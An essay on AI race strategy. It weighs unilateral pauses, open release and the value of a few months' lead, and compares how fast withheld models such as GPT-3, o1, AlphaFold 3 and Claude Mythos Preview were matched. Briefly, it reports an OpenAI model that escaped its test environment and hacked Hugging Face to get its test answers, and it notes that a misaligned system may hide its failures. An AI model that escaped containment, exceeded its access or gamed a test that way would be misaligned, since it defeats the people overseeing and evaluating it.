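Alexander opposes what he calls "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that a company worried about AI should stop regardless of what its rivals do and tell the public why. He objects that SURA offers no plan for what happens if the race continues, and that it would waste a careful company's chance to reach the threshold first and use its lead there. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

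Buterin answers that planning to spend a lead later gives a company a reason to build dangerous AI as fast as it can now. He argues that in practice the plan amounts to deciding that "we are the good guys" and accelerating. His objection applies most strongly to a company that has to race to build up a lead, since an inventor who already has one can spend it without first making anyone go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who are helping to make something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He adds that the practical differences between his position and Alexander's are smaller than they look.

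Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, thinks Alexander's argument fails against a more careful kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would move the affected staff to alignment and its existing products. If other companies did not follow, it could resume training. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

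Alexander might reply that a company could promise to pause if others do, but Irving does not think this is necessarily easier than pausing first. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses first only has to control its own behaviour, and it learns from the response whether a joint pause is possible. If nobody follows, it has used some of its lead before the point where Greenblatt and Larsen think a month is worth most, but its researchers will have had that time to build the tests a later pause would need.

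## The case that a few months change little

The arguments for secrecy, staged release, safety defaults and a late pause all depend on the assumption that a developer with a lead of a few months can change the outcome. Some people doubt this because they think the technology will develop in much the same way whoever is first, or that the rest of society can defend itself. Others think alignment is so hard that solving it will take years.

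### Whether it matters who is first

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs able people and the right existing parts. For example, several people built steamboats once the steam engine they all needed existed.

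The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that independent rediscovery is the normal case. Many discoveries look like one person's work, he thought, only because others close to the answer gave up when they saw it in print. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, most involving two people and a few involving six or more.

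This suggests that if an inventor keeps quiet, someone else will eventually announce the same invention, but it doesn't show how soon. Merton later reported that in about a fifth of the 264 cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, while in about a third they were ten or more years apart. So the first inventor can have a long lead even when the invention is close to inevitable.

Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2025 founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, apply the idea to AI. Their essay *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream running down a valley rather than a ship steered by a captain. It argues that each technology becomes possible when earlier ones are in place, and that separate societies tend to find the same ones. The peoples of the Americas, for example, developed farming and cities without contact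 with Europe or Asia. The founders concede that societies sometimes give up a technology, but not one that brings large economic or military advantages. They conclude that a developer can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

That conclusion suits a company that sells automation, but that doesn't make it wrong. The weakness is that the evidence is about whether an invention arrives, and a safety-focused inventor also wants to influence what form it takes.

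Physics made nuclear reactors likely but did not determine how safe each one would be. By the 1950s several countries could build them, and they chose different designs. In the standard American type, ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away. Soviet engineers built one type in which graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them, so boiling could speed the reaction up. This contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. But the American design did not stop Soviet engineers from building theirs.

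### The case for open release

Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, but two years later he was arguing for open release. By then he had co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 and let anyone download it. On the group's blog, he defended releasing its models (InfoQ, 2021).

EleutherAI's post *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that much important safety work is impossible without a model's weights. Researchers need them to study what happens inside a model, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which few academics could afford to train. Leahy told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, that such models would become cheap whatever EleutherAI did, and that its biggest influence would be to give such researchers access.

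EleutherAI also thought that withholding the model would not stop the most dangerous users. It guessed that the worst 1% would do more than 99% of the damage, and that the well-funded ones among them could build their own models. OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. Keeping the model private would then leave the worst actors with models of their own and everyone else unable to study the threat. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which people learned to live with even though it made forgery easier.

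Whether this is right depends on who gains more from a public model. The guess about the worst 1% is plausible for propaganda, where a government with a large budget can do far more than a hobbyist. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a small group with little money might do enormous harm with expert help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks society can mostly manage misuse by weak actors but makes an exception for these weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

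EleutherAI's reasoning, however, gives an inventor who has published nothing a good reason to keep quiet. EleutherAI says in its post that OpenAI did over 99% of the damage of releasing GPT-3 when it published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. An inventor with an unannounced architecture has not yet done that damage.

EleutherAI was confident about models of GPT-3's size because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. But it wrote in the same post that it would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". A powerful system of a new kind is much more like that model than like GPT-3, at least until somebody has tested it thoroughly.

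### Whether society can defend itself

A developer's choices might also matter less than how quickly everyone else adapts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If a hospital needs five years to learn to use a new system properly, receiving it three months later makes little difference.

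Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had set out the underlying view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society through people's decisions about how to use it. They do not think of AI as a separate species that might take over.

Kapoor and his colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. Examples include email filters that catch fraudulent messages and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail. These measures protect people no matter who wrote the message or caused the failure. Kapoor and his colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still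 work when an attacker has one.

The argument about slow institutions is strongest for AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, because both depend on organisations adopting it. It is weaker for harm done by criminals or by an AI system acting on its own, since neither has to wait for institutions to adopt AI. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which had not adopted the model, in search of the answers to its test.

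Resilience is still a good answer to that kind of incident, since better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it. But people need time to build defences and need to know what to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing the pace of change can give "valuable time to shape technology's impacts". So a lead still has value under the resilience view, which suggests using it to help people outside the laboratory and giving priority to defences that someone can put in place within months.

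### Why the AI Futures Project wants years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, companies would reach superintelligence in 2030 without intervention. The authors put the chance of something like this scenario happening at only 5% to 20%.

The AI Futures Project's plan would eliminate leads. Companies would have to publish their AI research so that dozens of them around the world could catch up with the leaders. Governments would inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and researchers would use those systems to work on alignment. Replying to comments on the project's announcement, one author said the plan relies on many people having such systems for many years.

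Kokotajlo explained why he thinks this takes years in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised. Rodriguez asked why OpenAI couldn't just learn from the Hugging Face incident, fix the problem and keep handling problems that way. Kokotajlo answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late, because a misaligned system may conceal them.

He also expects delays to add up. Developers may go through several new kinds of AI on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each, and may have to stop and start again with a different architecture. If they have to stop four times, and each time need three months to find the fault, change the design and retrain, the delays total a year, and a three-month lead covers only one of them. Any alignment tax would add to the delay. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed,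 just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety.

AI help shortens the work, but not to months. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. With a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, he finds it plausible that the work would take a few years. Those researchers would do 100 billion years of human thinking every year, so labour would not be scarce. If the work still took years, the delay would presumably come from the training runs and the search for hidden failures. He also assumes that these AI researchers are already aligned, so developers would have to solve part of the problem before they could use them.

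Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, even though AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers. If this gap persists, researchers using AI will get less alignment work done in a short pause than its supporters hope. Newer systems may close the gap, however, and Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research entirely by about the end of 2028.

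The value of a few months depends on how hard one thinks alignment is. Suppose the work, with AI help, is equally likely to take any length of time up to ten years. Three months then give a 2.5% chance of finishing it. Now suppose instead that nobody knows even roughly how long it will take, so the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 months. This makes 1 to 10 months, 10 to 100 months and 100 to 1,000 months equally likely. The chance of finishing is then about 16% in three months and 69% in ten years. Ten years are far more useful than three months in both cases, but three months are nearly useless only in the first. Kokotajlo would put very little weight on the shortest times, since he thinks even a year is probably too short.

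The argument that years are needed is therefore a good reason to prefer an agreement, but a weaker reason to waste a lead if there is no agreement. Alexander likewise argues that companies that can't stop the race can still use their lead "more or less wisely". Greenblatt worked on both *AI 2040* and the roadmap for a short lead, and evidently sees no contradiction between them.

A company's short lead could also help bring about a long delay, but it could at most start the process. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the two governments to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the equipment for checking that both sides keep an agreement would take another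 one to two years to develop, which is longer than a lead of a few months.

Even supporters of a long delay don't want it to last indefinitely without progress. In the same post, Alexander warns that arms agreements tend to collapse, and that a country might secretly keep about 1.5% of its chips and use them to overtake the other side after a decade or more. He also notes that computers and methods improve. Once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be doing it.

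A new architecture could bring on this last problem much sooner. The plan works by tracking chips in large data centres, and would fail if an invention let people build dangerous AI on a handful of chips. The plan also requires research to be published, which would give the invention to everyone. One commenter on the scenario objects that newly published techniques might also make existing open-weight models dangerous, and another that nobody could take the research back once it was published. The inventor of such an architecture would have strong reason to want years of delay, but little reason to expect this kind of agreement to provide them.

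### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement between these people and those who want to use a lead is about values, such as how much risk is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits. Much of it turns on questions of fact:

- How soon do rivals match a new ability? Merton's discoveries include gaps of a few days and gaps of decades.
- What do people do with the time? Three months of repairing known weaknesses might prevent a lot of harm even if alignment remains unsolved, while three months in which nobody prepares only change the date.
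- Do safety features survive copying, and how many followers copy the first version at all?
- How do rivals respond when a leader holds back? Lifland hopes that restraint would make China more willing to negotiate. Mechanize's founders expect somebody else to go ahead.
- What does a delay achieve in the end? Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably leave alignment unsolved, but he also told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare. A delay too short for alignment research could still be long enough for some of that preparation.

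## How soon other withheld models were matched

Whether a lead leaves time to prepare depends on how long others take to build something comparable. With GPT-2, the public waited just over six months for a model of similar quality. Companies have since withheld several other models, and these cases give a rough idea of how much time withholding gains.

Two dates matter in each case. The developer's lead ends when any rival matches the model, and its control over who uses that ability ends when the public can download a comparable model.

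### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper described the design and the training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights, training code or data. From June, approved customers could use the model through an online interface. OpenAI (2020) explained that it offered access this way because it needed the revenue, because few organisations could run such a large model, and because it could cut off a customer who misused the interface but could not take back published weights.

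Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), using case studies of nine models and conversations with about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but did not publish it until December 2021. So OpenAI had lost its lead over DeepMind a year before this became public.

The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 took 23 months. In May 2022 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team largely followed GPT-3's published settings. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests and did worse on three. Across the 14 tests that Cottier compared, it was about 2% less accurate.

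Two months later BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, which anyone could download. But in November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. Meta's first Llama models probably changed that in early 2023, almost three years after the GPT-3 paper.

Matching GPT-3 gave the public the ability OpenAI had withheld in 2020, but by then OpenAI had a better model. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models under the same conditions and found that a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, was the most accurate. Open models trailed the best closed ones on every core task, although OPT, BLOOM and a Chinese model called GLM had greatly narrowed the gap.

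The cost of computing explains much of the long wait. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta's figures two years later were lower, at $1.7 million and $6 million, mainly because it had newer chips. The work was still hard. Meta used 992 of those chips, and hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months.

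The files OpenAI withheld mattered much less to a company like Meta. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, which was also trying to replicate GPT-3, by two months. The lack of a suitable dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks, but copying GPT-3's published settings saved it about a month. These are rough estimates, and EleutherAI in any case stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters.

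Withholding the weights had a larger effect, because using a model costs far less than training one. Cottier estimates that someone running BLOOM independently could generate 150 million English words for about $240 in computing. A propagandist who could never have trained such a model could easily afford to run one.

### DALL-E 2 and o1

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. The company published a paper on the method but kept the weights and gradually let people in from a waiting list. Google announced a comparable system, Imagen, seven weeks later and withheld it too. In August, about four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion.

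Stable Diffusion was often worse than DALL-E 2 at following complicated requests, but it ran on a good gaming computer. Stability AI's founder put the cost of training it at about $600,000. Researchers in Germany had published the model's method in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, so OpenAI could not have prevented Stable Diffusion by keeping its own method secret.

OpenAI was more secretive about o1, a reasoning model it released in preview in September 2024. It did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It said it hid the full reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage, since a rival could have trained a model on that reasoning.

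The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and reported that it beat o1-preview on two mathematics tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, and a paper on how it trained the model. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored slightly higher than the full o1 on a set of American competition problems (79.8% to 79.2%), but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%).

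DeepSeek worked out the main part of the method without seeing o1's reasoning. It gave an existing language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, and the model learned to reason at length. OpenAI had already said publicly that it used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, so rivals knew what to try. DeepSeek later said its reinforcement learning stage cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model. Neither figure includes earlier research.

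OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also training on its models' answers. How much that contributed is uncertain, but hiding the reasoning clearly did not give OpenAI much extra time.

### AlphaFold 3

The date when other models matched AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on the test used. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins together with the molecules they bind to, which is useful for designing drugs. According to Quanta Magazine, DeepMind found in its own analysis that AlphaFold 3 was about 76% accurate for proteins with small molecules, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

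DeepMind described the design in detail but released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, with a daily limit and no commercial use. More than 1,000 of them signed a letter criticising the journal *Nature* for publishing the paper on those terms. DeepMind then promised to release the weights for academic use within six months, and did so on November 11.

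By then another model had matched AlphaFold 3, at least on DeepMind's headline test. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024), dated September 9, reports that the start-up's model scored 77% against AlphaFold 3's 76%. The company published the weights, at first only for non-commercial use. In November a group at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could use as well.

DeepMind's paper had disclosed much of what the MIT group needed. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) explain that they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to DeepMind's paper. They then changed the parts they thought they could improve, such as the order of some calculations, and trained their model with about a quarter of the computing time DeepMind had used. They also saved work by using about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold,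 an academic project that had earlier replicated AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 3 kept its advantage on harder problems. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* tested the models on how antibodies attach to their targets, using examples they had not seen in training, and found AlphaFold 3 better than both Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The gap mattered because many valuable drugs are based on antibodies. In February 2026, 21 months after the announcement, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* still said only that similar models had come close to fully matching AlphaFold 3.

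Rebuilding the whole system, including its training data, took longer than matching its main score. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that OpenFold released a preview of its replication in October 2025, after 17 months. The project had used about $17 million of donated computing, mostly to recreate training data. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of predictions from AlphaFold 2, and OpenFold had to generate its own. Its team told Science News that some differences remained because the published description left out important details.

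### The cases side by side

The months in the table start from the public announcement. The costs are only roughly comparable, because some cover a single training run and others a whole project.

| Model | Held back | First match by anyone | First comparable model with weights outsiders could get | Follower's computing cost | Quality of the public match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Larger models' weights, training code, data | Grover, over 3 months | OpenGPT-2, 6 months | About $50,000 for one run | Slightly behind |
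| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights, training code, data | Gopher, 7 months | OPT-175B, 23 months, on application | About $6 million in total | About 2% less accurate |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Weights, training code, data | Imagen, under 2 months | Stable Diffusion, 4.5 months | About $600,000 for training | Weaker on complicated requests |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Weights, code | Chai-1, 4 months | Chai-1, 4 months | Not published for Chai-1 | Level on small molecules, behind on antibodies |
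| o1, September 2024 | Weights, training recipe, full reasoning | DeepSeek's preview, 10 weeks | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months | About $6 million, without earlier research | Level on mathematics, behind on science |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access to the model | Depends on the test | Open models were generally 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity | Not published | Depends on the test |

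In four of the first five cases, outsiders could get the weights of a comparable model within about six months. These cases probably make matching look easier than it is, because many people wanted to copy these famous models and groups that fail to replicate a model rarely publish the failure. EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 is known only because the group worked in public. The table is therefore a fair guide to how soon the fastest follower arrives, which ends the lead, but it doesn't reliably show how long any particular rival will take.

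A developer that withholds a model doesn't always have a lead. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, and decided not to release it widely because of the risk of fraud. Companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning, so criminals didn't have to wait for a competitor to match Voice Engine.

### What makes a match fast or slow

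Anyone without a large budget has to wait at least until training becomes affordable. According to Cottier, training cost was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. He was 85% confident that no university, small company or independent group had built a comparable model by itself in the first two years. But the cost falls even if the leader reveals nothing more. Newer chips lowered it, and DeepMind published a better rule in March 2022 for balancing a model's size against its training data, which separately cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds.

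When OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind and Google could afford to build something like it and already had enough chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they had not realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably making them larger would improve them. DeepMind, which was already becoming interested, took seven months to surpass GPT-3, while Google, which had paid less attention, took about 18 months.

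The announcement itself gives rivals of that kind most of what they need. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software tools.

The amount of published detail matters more for smaller followers. AlphaFold 3's supplement gave the MIT group a complete starting point, and OpenFold's data saved the group a large expense. Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, datasets and smaller models make it easier to build the model the leader kept private. The leader controls only part of this process, because other groups publish much of the material.

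Refusing access can also lead others to build their own versions. MIT News describes AlphaFold 3's restrictions as the start of a global race to build a version that companies could use. Drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google. The academic teams that built their own versions of GPT-2 had similar motives. Supervised access removes this reason to build a copy, but it doesn't deter competitors who want the market for themselves.

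### Building on the leader's model

Even supervised access can help a competitor. Suppose a company trains three generations of a model, at $100 million each, and each generation does much of the research needed for the next. A follower could pay for access to the third and use it to build a fourth without paying to train the first two. On this argument, a leader whose AI does its research gains a less lasting advantage than it expects, because it sells its rivals access to that AI.

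But the leader can use its own model first. If it starts using the third generation three months before releasing it, and each company needs six months with that model to build the fourth, the leader still finishes three months ahead. The follower has saved a lot of money and reduced its lag to the time the leader waited before the release. This assumes that the follower has similar computing power and can use the model as freely as the leader does.

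The leader can weaken both assumptions. It can sell a less capable version, limit how much work each customer can run, or offer a narrow product that helps doctors but is little use for AI research. It can also forbid customers from building competing models, although a request to fix a training program looks much like any other programming task. The follower's remaining options are to steal the weights or to train on the leader's answers.

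DeepSeek showed that this last method can be powerful when the reasoning is visible. It trained six smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with R1, and they became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek had found a recipe similar to o1's even though o1's reasoning was hidden, but hiding it kept other followers from using this shortcut until DeepSeek published R1.

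For the inventor, this is another drawback of learning from users, because rivals can also use the system in their own work for as long as it is widely available.

### When the method is secret too

None of the companies in the table kept a new architecture completely secret. They all announced what their models could do, and most had published the underlying design or built on one that others knew. There are only guesses about how long a match would take if nothing leaked. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier research on how models improve with size, another developer would have found one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

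Isomorphic Labs came closer to full secrecy in February 2026, when it announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 called IsoDDE. The company's 27-page report gave results but almost nothing about the method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was a major advance and that "we know nothing of the details". The company's president called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-1, doubted that private data was essential to the results and treated them as a new target to beat.

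Because outsiders cannot run IsoDDE freely, they can compare their models only with the results Isomorphic chose to publish. So it may be hard to tell when another model has matched it, since a model could do well on those tests and still be far behind on others. But rivals still learned from the announcement that a large improvement was possible, including on molecules very unlike those in the training data.

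An inventor who announces nothing would withhold even that clue, and might keep the lead for longer than any company in the table.

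## What defenders did with early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to organisations that could fix the flaws the model found, an approach called defender-first access. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, nobody outside the company could have prepared for it.

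Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from being good at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

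Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It wanted the partners to repair important software before attackers had similar models, but warned that this work might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

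On June 2, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. At least one rival already had a comparable model by then.

### How long the lead lasted

On April 30, 23 days after the announcement, AISI published its tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had solved 52.4%. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. The network had no active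 defenders, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

By these tests, Anthropic's lead lasted about three weeks from the announcement. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they had perhaps six weeks or more. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 well before April 7, and withholding Mythos Preview could not have stopped that work. AISI regards such abilities as a by-product of models getting better at programming, reasoning and working alone, improvements every leading company was pursuing.

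However, GPT-5.5 had matched only an early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. So Anthropic probably still had some lead in May.

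The date when attackers can use such a model matters more to defenders. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 safeguards against harmful requests, but AISI's researchers found a general way around them in six hours. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Attackers who wanted a model they could run privately and without safeguards had to wait longer. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, still scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Defenders therefore had from a few weeks to more than half a year, depending on the attacker.

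The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have skipped the restriction, or that it restricted access because it lacked the computing power to serve more users. A shortage may have played a part, since Anthropic also rationed the public model that followed. But Anthropic may not have known in early April how close OpenAI was, and even a few weeks of early access helped partners who could act quickly.

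### What the partners fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the quickest. On April 21, nine days before AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is not controlled, because Mozilla may also have put more effort into the later search. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) points out that more than 100 developers had worked for about two months on making Firefox safer.

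By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

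Anthropic gave a total for the flaws that partners had found, but not for those they had fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot count them. This private patching may have been the most successful part of the programme, but it is also the hardest to check.

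### Why open-source software took longer

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies and governments depend on many of these projects, but their maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

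A model can flag a flaw in minutes, but people have to do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the problem, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and release it. The patch protects only users who install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

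Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw, and most of that time remained. Anthropic might also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Finally, it admitted that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much.

These explanations can be tested against later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, and the November figures include some flaws that other Claude models found.

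| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws rose from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, more than 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. So the 90-day period explains little of the delay. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458. Some of these need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check and expects some to be false alarms.

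Checking was also slow. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to customers fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. If so, a stronger model would have done little for the open-source projects unless they also had more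 people to act on its findings.

The delay is dangerous because someone else may find the same flaw before users have the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now work out how to exploit a flaw from public clues, which leaves less time between disclosure and attack. A maintainer who once had weeks to get a patch to users may now have much less time.

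### What the critics said

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

He was right about the patches. His claim about other models is harder to settle. AISI's April tests support it, but its later ones do not, and they measured the ability to carry out attacks as well as to find flaws. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to attackers. As a partial solution, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding, a code computed from its details. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash, and a match proves that Anthropic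 did not alter the record. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the public record most closely. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity found that Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws had 202 marked as fixed, while its dashboard summary gave 421. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, wondered whether an AI had helped compile the ledger with too little review. He also found that Claude tended to overstate how serious flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

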